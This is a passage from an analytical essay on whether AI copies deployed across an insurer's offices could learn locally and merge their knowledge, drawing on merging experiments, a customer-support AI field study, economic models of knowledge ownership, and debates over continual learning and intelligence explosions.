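Some subjects conflict more than others. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, trained separate models for mathematics, science and programming, and merged them in pairs. Merging mathematics with programming improved both. With all four merging rules they tried, including TIES, the merged mathematics and science model did worse in both subjects than the single-subject models. One model trained on a mixture of mathematics and science also did worse than the single-subject models, so pooling the data doesn't always avoid interference.

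They traced the difference to how far the two updates used the same weights. For each weight, they compared the changes x and y that the two subjects made:

overlap = 2|xy| / (x² + y²)

The measure is 0 if only one subject changed the weight and 1 if both changed it by the same amount. In the two-weight example, it is 0.8 for a and 0 for b. Most weights scored close to 0 for mathematics and programming, but many more scored high for mathematics and science. The measure ignores whether the changes go in the same direction, so a high value shows only where a conflict could arise.

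Zhong and colleagues then changed how the model was trained before the merge. During a short warm-up, they recorded which weights each subject changed most, then trained the model to perform well even if those weights later shifted a little. Merged models trained this way did better than single-subject ones in every pairing, by more than four points on average. The insurer would therefore do better to prepare its copies for merging from the start than to look for a clever merging rule at the end. Evans, Etheridge and colleagues (2026) also suggest, in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection*, that merging only a few of a network's layers can keep most of the benefit, while merging all of them can add errors because changes in different layers affect one another.

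Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on combining separate bodies of facts. They imagined a hospital, a newsroom and a software company that each want to add facts to one model without showing anyone their documents. In the simplest test, one contributor trained an update on medical facts and another trained one on everything else, using a model with 1.7 billion weights. Each could use only half the available room in each weight's rounding interval, so that the two updates could be added without leaving it. Each contributor also trained its update to leave the model's behaviour on general text unchanged.

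Before the merge, the writers could recall 92.9% of their facts on average, and the merged model recalled 86.6%. The preparation made most of the difference. When the two writers trained in the ordinary way, they started at 94.4%, but only 20.5% remained after averaging and 25.6% after TIES. With more writers, even careful preparation stopped working:

| Number of writers | Recall before merging | Recall after merging | Worst-off writer after merging |
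|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 50.7% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

With four writers, the two with the most material (432 and 508 sentences) each kept 56% of their facts, while the two with only 68 and 156 sentences kept 24% and 3%. This is worrying for an insurer whose small offices hold a lot of its local knowledge, although a larger model might have room for more writers.

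To test whether the trouble came from two writers changing the same weights, Liu and colleagues also gave each writer its own layers. Two writers working on artificial facts could recall 35% and 39% of them before the merge, but only 23% and 15% after it. Overlapping changes therefore can't fully explain the loss. All the artificial facts used the same sentence patterns with different names, and each writer's update changed the model's answers to the other writers' questions almost as much as its answers to its own. Claims from different offices also look much alike, so an update meant for one town could easily affect decisions about another.

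Averaging in rounds helped a lot. Liu and colleagues had four writers train briefly, average their updates and start again from the result, keeping the total amount of training the same as before. The merged model recalled 4.5% of the facts after the first round, 29.0% after the third and 77.7% after the sixth, when the lowest-scoring writer reached 70.4%. After each merge, a writer could identify which of its facts the others had disturbed and repair them in the next round. But once an update is merged into the shared weights, nobody can remove it separately, which matters if a writer later finds a mistake or withdraws its permission.

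Eight writers reached only 27.2% after six rounds, and one of them kept nothing. With a different rule, which kept only the largest change to each weight, eight writers reached 81.3%, but one of them again ended with nothing, which a firm that looked only at the average would miss.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose merged models kept improving slightly as the number merged rose to nine, but the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text in general subjects, where much of what one specialist learns is useful to the others. Liu and colleagues asked for particular facts that only one writer had. Merging appears to work well for skills that many copies learn in similar forms, and badly for facts that only one has learned.

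### Patel's suggestion and Sutskever's reply

The largest claim about combining copies came up in a 2025 conversation between Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever was criticizing the idea of a finished AI that can already do every job. He pointed out that people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very keen student who knows little and has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

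In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel then described two things that might follow from such a learner. It might become better than people at AI research and so improve itself. Or, even without self-improvement, instances of one model might take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them as a person would, and keep "amalgamating their learnings". The result would be one model able to do every job, which Patel thought would in effect be superintelligent, since people can't merge their minds. He asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from this.

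Sutskever neither endorsed nor disputed Patel's claim that merging what many copies have learned would produce superintelligence. He thought rapid economic growth was likely, and very rapid growth possible for some time, because there would be strong pressure to use an AI that learned quickly and could be copied. But he also said that the world is very big and that different parts of it move at different speeds. Growth might be faster in countries with friendlier rules, and he found the outcome hard to predict.

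Patel argued that merging should be physically possible because human learning and digital computers both exist, so somebody only has to combine the two. This is a reasonable argument that no law of nature forbids such a system, but it gives little idea of how hard one would be to build. Sutskever said later in the conversation that nobody yet knows how to build a system that generalizes as reliably as people do, and that he expected current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out".

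Patel's scenario requires AI to learn a job as well as a person does, and to combine what it learns from thousands of jobs without losing any of it. Cursor's models show that one system can learn from millions of uses when they all have the same goal. The merging experiments cover far fewer skills than an economy has, and when they merged separate facts, problems appeared at four to eight contributors. A company might get some of the same effect by keeping a separate adapter for each job instead of merging them. It would then have many specialists, but not the single mind Patel describes, which could notice that something it learned as a plumber explains a puzzle it met as a claims handler.

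## Capturing an organization's knowledge, and the limits on sharing it

At least one copy has to learn what the insurer knows from the people who know it before copies can share it. Staff can write down what they know about the builder's padded estimates, but writing doesn't work well for tacit skills, such as getting a frightened claimant to explain what happened. To capture those skills, the firm can record skilled people at work and train a model on the records.

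Suppose the insurer has kept its best handler's written chats with customers. The developer gives the model a chat up to one of her replies, has it predict that reply, and adjusts the weights to make her real reply more likely. After thousands of chats, the model gets good at predicting when she will ask another question instead of giving an answer. Nobody has given the model her rule for choosing between the two, and she may not know she has one. If the records also show how each claim ended, the developer can make chats from claims that ended well count more in training.

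Polanyi thought that a film of a worker's movements could help a learner, who would still have to find the knack of putting them together. When a model is trained on a firm's records, the training process has to find that knack, and it can only use what the records contain. If an employee judged a phone call by the caller's tone and the firm kept only her typed notes, the reason for her decision is missing.

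### A trial with customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied a tool of this kind at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered customers' technical questions by written chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

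The tool used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tended to ask more questions before offering a solution. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and they could ignore them. On average, they followed 38%.

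The data cover 5,172 agents and three million chats. Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were available to train them and the budget was limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how each agent's work changed after getting the tool with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months. Before getting the tool, agents solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour.

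| Agents given the tool | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% in their 2023 draft, close to the revised figure. Most of the gain came from agents finishing chats faster and handling more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction stayed about the same. New agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

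Managers chose who got the tool first, and they tended to choose stronger agents. This could have inflated the results, and the estimated gain was higher, at 24%, before the researchers compared each agent with her own earlier work. A pilot that assigned about 50 agents at random gave similar results to the main study, but its control group's records were missing, so the researchers compared the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the tool.

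The most skilled agents did slightly worse on two measures of quality, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction. The suggestions may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also reports signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

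### What happened when the tool failed

The tool sometimes stopped working for a few minutes or hours. One morning in September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages showed whether agents had learned anything from the tool or had only been copying its suggestions.

During an outage, agents who had used the tool for a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start improved, perhaps because they had seen how customers responded to the suggestions. Those who had often ignored the suggestions did not improve, however long they had used the tool.

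The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Chats during outages were 15 to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived, compared with 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. Taken literally, that would mean the tool slowed people down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare and that customers may have brought different problems on those days. They also had no record of whether agents solved the problems in individual chats, and a short chat may have gone badly. The outages are fairly good evidence that some agents learned something lasting, but not of how much they learned.

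### Whether the best agents' practice spread

The people with the most to learn gained the most, and the top performers gained little from suggestions based on their own work. We'd expect this if the tool had passed on the top performers' habits. The chats of high- and low-skilled agents also became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The low-skilled agents changed more.

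But beginners might gain most from any kind of help. The tool also found documents for them and improved their English, especially in the Philippines. Its developer had separately trained it to show empathy and avoid unprofessional language. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't compare the tool with one trained only on average agents' chats, so they can't isolate the effect of the top performers' practice. They call their analysis of the wording "only suggestive", since customers may have started asking about different things.

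The study shows that a model trained on records of work can make beginners much better at a job, and the spread of good practice is probably part of the reason. Know-how seems to have spread between an organization's sites more easily here than in the transfers Szulanski studied. Nobody had to identify the best practice, explain it or visit another office, although each agent needed a three-hour training session.

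### Turning a person's knowledge into the firm's property

If an AI model can learn a handler's skill from records, the firm can keep using the skill after she leaves. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a headquarters and two local managers to work out how this might change who owns and controls a business. For example, each manager might run an insurance office, where the office and her knowledge of the town are each worthless without the other.

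The manager decides how much effort to put into learning about the town. No contract can specify that effort, so she considers how much of the resulting profit she could bargain for. If she owns the office, she can threaten to run it alone, which gets her a bigger share and makes the effort more worthwhile. If headquarters owns the office, she can't use her knowledge anywhere else. Owning it doesn't give headquarters any more reason to invest either, because the office is no use to it without her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that she should own the office as long as nobody can separate her knowledge from her. This is a version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot.

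AI changes the answer if it can put her knowledge into a form that headquarters can own. Headquarters can then hold the knowledge and the office together, and coordinate the two offices. Let λ be how many times more her effort yields when headquarters directs both offices. Let α be the return on her effort when she works alone, as a fraction of the return when she works with headquarters. Leaving out the parts that are equal under both arrangements, her incentive to invest is proportional to

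λ/6 if headquarters owns the offices, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the offices, so central ownership is sure to be better if it also strengthens the managers' incentives, which it does when λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager working alone would get 20% of the return she gets with headquarters, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%.

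Headquarters also needs to be able to process all that information. If it can handle only K of N similar offices, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With a hundred offices and the same α of 20%, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs coordination to multiply returns about twelvefold. If it can follow all hundred, it needs an increase of only about 20%. This is lower than the 60% for two offices because the bargaining shares change with the number of managers. Copying could favour central control even if the copies never learn, because headquarters could assign one copy to each office's files, though it would still have to combine their reports into one plan.

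Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find precedents. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples fit the theory, but most of that growth came before modern AI and had other causes too, so they are weak evidence about what AI will do.

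### Who wants the recording made

The same bargaining rule shows why a worker might object to being recorded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a senior claims handler and her insurer together earn 100,000 dollars a year from difficult claims, and neither could earn anything from them alone. The Shapley value gives each of them 50,000. Now suppose a model trained on her records lets the insurer earn 70,000 without her. She adds only 30,000, so she gets 15,000 and the insurer gets 85,000. In this example, she should refuse to be recorded unless the insurer pays her more than the 35,000 a year she would lose.

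In practice, she may not be able to refuse, because the claims software already keeps everything she types. She also gains little by refusing if a colleague with the same skill agrees.

At the support centre, top performers supplied many of the examples that trained the tool but got little help from it. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay. They thought the tool had probably raised some bonuses, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. A top agent could therefore end up earning less because her own chats had made her colleagues faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay records to check whether this happened. They suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training. One manager told them that some centres already had skilled agents reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better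 ones.

Firms have a reason to pay for this, since the model will need new examples. The best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If they stop working out their own solutions, the next version will have less to learn from. The study found no sign of this in the period it covered, when agents who started with later versions gained about as much as those who started with earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry more broadly that people will invest less in their own skills if their knowledge no longer gives them bargaining power.

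The insurer would be in the handler's position if it let an AI company train a general model on its claims, because rival insurers could then rent a model containing some of its know-how. The insurer therefore has good reason to record its own staff but keep the records from the developer. Knowledge can also move from headquarters to people outside it, such as independent agents. An agent who can rent a model with a large insurer's expertise may not need the insurer.

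### Knowledge that nobody recorded

A claims handler driving home past a garage may notice a car that the garage had reported as scrapped, and then check the garage's next invoice more closely. The firm's files don't record why, so a model trained on them can learn only that she sometimes questions this garage.

The support tool made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a topic. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems the most, by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the common problems, and the tool probably had too little material on the rarest.

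Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare cases and physical skills are hard to capture, and that people often read faces and voices better than machines do. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves and firms collect more data. That seems right for phone calls, which are easy to record, but less so for what a handler sees on her way home, unless the firm has her wear a camera.

### Facts that are true in only one place, or only for a while

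Suppose one insurer lets claims handlers waive a 200-dollar deductible for long-standing customers, and another forbids it. A model trained on both firms' records may learn to waive the deductible some of the time, which breaks the second firm's rule and applies the first firm's inconsistently. This problem differs from interference, because even if merging preserved both rules, the model would still need information about which firm's rule to apply. The developer can label every record with the firm's name, or keep each firm's rules in separate notes or adapters.

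Sometimes nobody realizes that a label is needed. Filipino support agents often told customers to have a blessed day, which is correct English and a common courtesy among the agents but unusual in the United States. A model trained on their chats could easily learn to use the phrase with customers everywhere.

Other facts go out of date. The builder who pads his estimates may retire and leave the business to his honest daughter, while a model trained on his old estimates keeps taking 15% off hers. The developer then has to retrain the model and check that it no longer applies the discount.

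Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the company they studied had a fairly stable product and set of support questions. In a business that changes quickly, a tool trained on old records could encourage outdated practices. A manager at the support centre could tell an agent about a tax change at their weekly meeting, before there were any successful chats about it to train on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

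### Confidentiality and the dispute over Claude's discovery

The insurer may have a list of warning signs for staged car accidents that is useful only while the gangs don't know what is on it. Rival insurers would like the list too, and sharing it with them might reduce fraud across the industry, but the firm that compiled it would lose an advantage. Claims files also contain customers' medical and financial details. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that privacy law, limits on what data may be used for, and requirements to keep it in a particular country can prevent firms from pooling it.

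In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barred them from training their general models on a customer's data unless the customer agreed. Under terms like these, the insurer can still pool lessons from its own hundred offices, but the developer can't automatically add those lessons to a model that every insurer uses. Terms for personal accounts have often been looser, so it matters which account an employee uses for confidential work.

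A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to settle suspicions about this. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 instances of Claude had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The instances narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The system includes a long series of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

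Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he had already found the enzyme system that Claude was announced to have discovered. He had worked on the system for four years and suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's summary of a New York Times report. He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses in a private account.

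Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarizes what Mestre told CNN in October. He called the two results "essentially the same finding". But he did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the company's description implied.

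Anthropic said in September that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. That statement appeared in the New York Times report, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the statement is accurate, it rules out the two most obvious ways Mestre's drafts could have reached the search.

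The two groups may well have made the discovery independently. Earlier studies had identified one of the system's enzymes, which gave others a place to start. Mestre's suggestion about human direction is also plausible. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors on Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. But this doesn't show that anyone used Mestre's work, and outsiders can't compare the two findings while his remains unpublished.

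The insurer would face the same difficulty if a rival's AI started catching staged accidents with what looked like the insurer's own methods. Nobody can tell from a model's weights where a skill came from, so the insurer would have to rely on the developer's word or an audit of the developer's training records. Some firms will for that reason keep their most valuable knowledge away from outside models, even if every developer keeps its promises.

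### Testing the model again after each change

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, continual training could keep a model up to date with recent events if it didn't cause forgetting or unpredictable changes in behaviour. A lesson about one builder can affect decisions about others, so the insurer has to check both that the new version has learned the lesson and that it hasn't got worse at work the model already did well.

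This takes many test cases if the errors that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that the updated model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one claim in a thousand, the insurer would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen claims and find no serious mistakes. A model that made one in every thousand claims would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a person spent five minutes on each result, the checking would take 250 hours.

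One update shared by all hundred offices needs one such test, but if each office's copy learns separately, the insurer needs a hundred tests, or 25,000 hours of checking, every time the copies update. Automatic graders would reduce this work, but a grader that wrongly approves one answer in a hundred can't reliably detect errors that occur once in a thousand. The insurer could update less often, but then the river office might wait months for its copy to learn the lesson about cellars. It could also keep local facts in notes, which affect only the sessions that read them.

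Human staff also change a little every day, and no firm re-examines them all each morning. Firms can skip this check because one handler's new bad habit usually affects only her own claims, and a colleague may notice it. A bad update to shared weights would affect every office the same morning, so the insurer might first send each update to two or three offices and watch what happens to their claims.

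## How the advantage of copying depends on learning and merging

A copy that starts work in office 101 has the same general skill as every other copy. Any additional know-how it has on its first day depends on what the other hundred offices have learned that applies in the new town, and on how much of that the firm can pass on. A small calculation combines these two factors, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured them for claims handling.

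Count the work of a handler who knows both the trade and the town as 1. A share s of that value comes from general skill, and the rest, 1 − s, comes from local knowledge. Other offices have already learned a fraction p of the local part, since rivers flood in more than one town. Merging preserves a fraction r of what they learned. A copy at the new office then starts at

s + r × p × (1 − s)

If s = 0.6 and p = 0.5, local knowledge is worth 0.40, and half of that, 0.20, is useful at other sites. Without merging, the copy starts at 0.60. If merging preserves a fifth of that 0.20 (r = 0.2), the copy starts at 0.64, and if it preserves four fifths (r = 0.8), at 0.76. Perfect merging would raise the start to 0.80. The copy has to learn the remaining 0.20 on site because it concerns this town's own builders, garages and riverbank.

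In the merging tests by Liu and colleagues, r was about 0.93 with two contributors but only about 0.03 with eight. The share of a job that is general skill, s, can matter just as much. Perfect merging raises the starting point from 0.20 to 0.60 when s is 20%, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 when s is 90%.

Jobs probably differ a lot in this respect. METR's outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so if value means work done per hour, the newcomers started at 0.06 to 0.20 of the maintainers' value. At the software support centre, by contrast, much of the know-how must have been useful to more than one person, since a tool trained on colleagues' chats helped new agents so much.

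### Four AI workforces and a human one

We need a few more invented numbers to compare kinds of workforce. Suppose that saved notes hold half of what an office learns, that merging preserves 80% of what is useful elsewhere, and that anyone who can learn on the job knows the town fully after three years. A human recruit starts at 0.40 in a new office and at 0.50 in an old one, where colleagues and well-designed forms help.

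| | First day at a new office | Extra worker's first day at an old office | After three years in one office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fixed model with saved notes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weights learn, no merging | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights learn, with merging | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human recruit | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The fixed model outperforms the recruit at first. If she improves steadily, she overtakes it after one year, and her total work catches up with the model's after two. If handlers usually quit after eighteen months, the human office never catches up. The table also leaves out cost. A copy worth 0.60 may still be the better buy if it costs a tenth as much, at least for work where two mediocre handlers can replace a good one.

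For human firms, the figure of 0.50 at an old office may be too pessimistic, given the car plant's second shift. Copying has the smallest advantage at an old site when the site itself holds most of the know-how.

At a new office, a store of notes that holds half the useful lessons does surprisingly well, beating a merge that preserves a fifth of them (0.70 against 0.64). At an old office, notes fall behind an instance that has learned the whole job. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to pass what it learns between sessions in written files. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects saved memories to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Both could be right, since a worker at 0.80 is quite useful but still can't do the whole job.

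The table assumes that an old office keeps its own weights when the firm merges all the offices' weights. If the firm replaces the old office's weights with the merged model's, the river office could lose what only it had learned and drop from 1.00 to 0.76.

### Copying an instance that already knows the town

Copying can be very valuable without any merging. Suppose a storm floods the river town on Friday and the office needs twenty extra handlers by Monday. If the office's AI instance has been learning in its weights for three years, the firm can start twenty duplicates that already know the builders and the cellars and do the work of twenty experienced handlers. Twenty copies of the original model would do the work of twelve experienced handlers, and twenty human recruits would do the work of ten, if the firm could find them in a weekend.

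No human firm can do this. The twenty duplicates share the cost of three years of local learning, so N in the cost formula is no longer one or two. They also share the instance's mistakes. If it has been too hard on an honest garage, all twenty duplicates will be too. Once the storm is over, each duplicate will have learned from different claims. The firm can keep one and discard what the other nineteen learned, or try to merge them.

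The firm could also send a duplicate of the river instance to office 101. The duplicate would bring the river office's lessons but not those of the coast or the capital, and it might prepare for floods even if the new town is on a hill. If the river office alone has learned a quarter of what would help the new office, the duplicate starts at 0.65. Merging is better only if it preserves more than a quarter of what would help. A firm whose merges preserve a fifth would do better to copy the office whose town is most like the new one.

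### New releases in place of continual learning

A model that never learns on the job can still improve if its developer replaces it often enough. In September 2026, Patel discussed this with three AI researchers, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation, all three expected the gap between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. They would count continual learning as solved only when the gap reached an hour.

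If lessons arrive evenly and the developer releases a model every three months, the average lesson waits about six weeks for the next release, plus the time for training and testing. With weekly releases, it waits three and a half days. A six-week wait is fine for a lesson about drying out cellars before next winter, but too long for a password that changed this morning.

Releases are already frequent. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) lists several new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released within weeks of each other in September, including GPT-6 Sol and, a week later, GPT-6.1 Sol. Training may also take less computation than outsiders assumed. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic also had unreleased internal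 models dated August, September and November, but the insurer gains nothing from those until Anthropic sells access to them.

A release can be a small update to existing weights or a newly trained model. O'Neill said that hundreds of small updates for a single firm make a model forget general abilities, whether the updates use ordinary fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better, he said, but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model eventually stops improving with further training, which is why developers train new ones. Training a new model on everything at once avoids both the forgetting and the stalled improvement, and leaves nothing to merge, but it's hard to imagine doing that every hour.

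A more basic limit for the insurer is that a new release mainly raises s, the general skill. The release contains the insurer's own lessons only if the insurer shares them with the developer, in which case its rivals get them too. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the most that merging can add falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so better releases make merging less important. But rivals can rent the same model, so the firms that use it will differ mostly in what they have learned for themselves.

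### How soon copies could learn the rest

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that local knowledge was a bigger part of most jobs than AI researchers believed. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. In Patel's view, each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worthwhile to build a training process for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. He argued that people are valuable because they don't need a training process built for each such task.

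He also pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He thought this effort would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job.

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn in context, and developers have improved that ability since. He predicted that some lab would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. If he is right, AI would move slowly down the rows of the table.

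At the end of it he expected billions of human-like minds that could "copy and merge all their learnings". Such workers would also be easier to take on than people. They could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copying a proven instance would be much less risky than hiring a person, who may interview well and turn out badly.

Patel has since changed his timing. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to build a system that had them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research has many measurable goals and AI is good at pursuing them. He still says that GPT-6, which can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, can't be his video editor. A job like that has a low s for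 today's models.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a detailed version of the route that Patel now expects, a software intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. In response to the usual objection that AI would still need millions of examples of every job, the paper argues that these systems would first invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does.

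The argument depends on distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. The AlphaZero method trained networks that mastered chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. Likewise, a method developed on programming tasks inside a data centre might work for insurance claims, even if the network it produced there had learned nothing about insurance. This is plausible, though games and text are easier to practise on than a town.

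Forethought estimates that if a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that occupation. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does. Firms might refuse to share their records, but an AI company could offer to train a model for one firm's exclusive use. The model's learning would then not be merged with that of other firms, and Forethought accepts that this would be slower than pooling. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

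Merging would matter much less if copies learned quickly. Suppose a copy learns at a steady pace and takes three years to get from 0.60 to 1.00. In that time, the office loses about seven months of an experienced handler's work. If merging lets the copy start at 0.76, the office loses about two and a half months. If the copy could learn everything in one month, the office would lose about six days without merging and two days with it, so merging would save only about four days.

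But this works only if the copy has something to learn from in the town that month. It can't learn from a flood that hasn't happened yet, however quickly it learns. To handle rare events, office 101 needs the experience of other offices, in notes or in merged weights.

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data would slow the explosion itself. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code, as well as the paper that introduced it. If AIs doing research invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, so they might be worse at using it than at using the Transformer. They could write the missing material themselves, though this would take resources.

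Forethought thinks such costs would lengthen each step, but each step would still be shorter than the last. If successive advances would have taken twelve, six and three months, and each takes 50% longer, they take eighteen, nine and four and a half months. This assumes the extra time stays in proportion to the length of the step, which nobody has any experience of. The forecast of a year for other jobs also depends on the explosion happening, on the new way of learning working outside the data centre, and on firms letting AI watch their staff.

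### Whether one developer could pull far ahead

If merging works well, the developer with the most copies at work should learn the most, attract more customers and then learn even more. Patel doubted in his December essay that this would produce a runaway winner. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less. He suggested the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies.

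Such a law might resemble the pattern at the car plant, where defects halved each time the total number of cars built rose tenfold. If the same rate applied to deployed AI, which nobody has shown, a developer with ten times as many copies as its rivals would have AI that made half as many mistakes. Rivals could reduce this solid lead by copying the developer's method. Patel noted that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, had done very little to reduce competition.

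Robin Hanson had argued for a similar conclusion in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world (collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign its own mind might do so, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought ability comes mainly from "content", an enormous stock of detailed knowledge that many people build up and share, and that a clever design adds comparatively little.

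One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in one demonstration in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to build still better tools, much as an AI might improve itself. His ideas changed computing, but his team didn't dominate anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of makers and users.

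Yudkowsky objected that AI systems of different designs can't trade what they learn. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it in its own format. He argued that a new system will find it easier to learn from raw examples than from those concepts. Hanson replied that most technologies start in many styles and then settle on shared standards. He wrote that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

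Both men were partly right. Averaging the weights of two models that different firms trained from scratch usually produces a broken model, as Yudkowsky's objection suggests. But models can exchange notes written in ordinary language, and at the simulated bank, two companies' models each improved by reading the other's notes.

Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. A later essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, lists the dispute over Cyc among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge. Yudkowsky thought the project was unpromising, and he was right. Today's models learned from raw text with a fairly general method. But they needed a huge amount of it, which supports Hanson's view that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

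Hanson's view implies that even s in the calculation is mostly accumulated content, and that much of it passes between competing developers as well as between one firm's offices. Merging would then make the whole industry more capable without putting one company far ahead. But merged weights are easier to keep secret than Engelbart's mouse, so sharing may work less well for them than it did for his tools.

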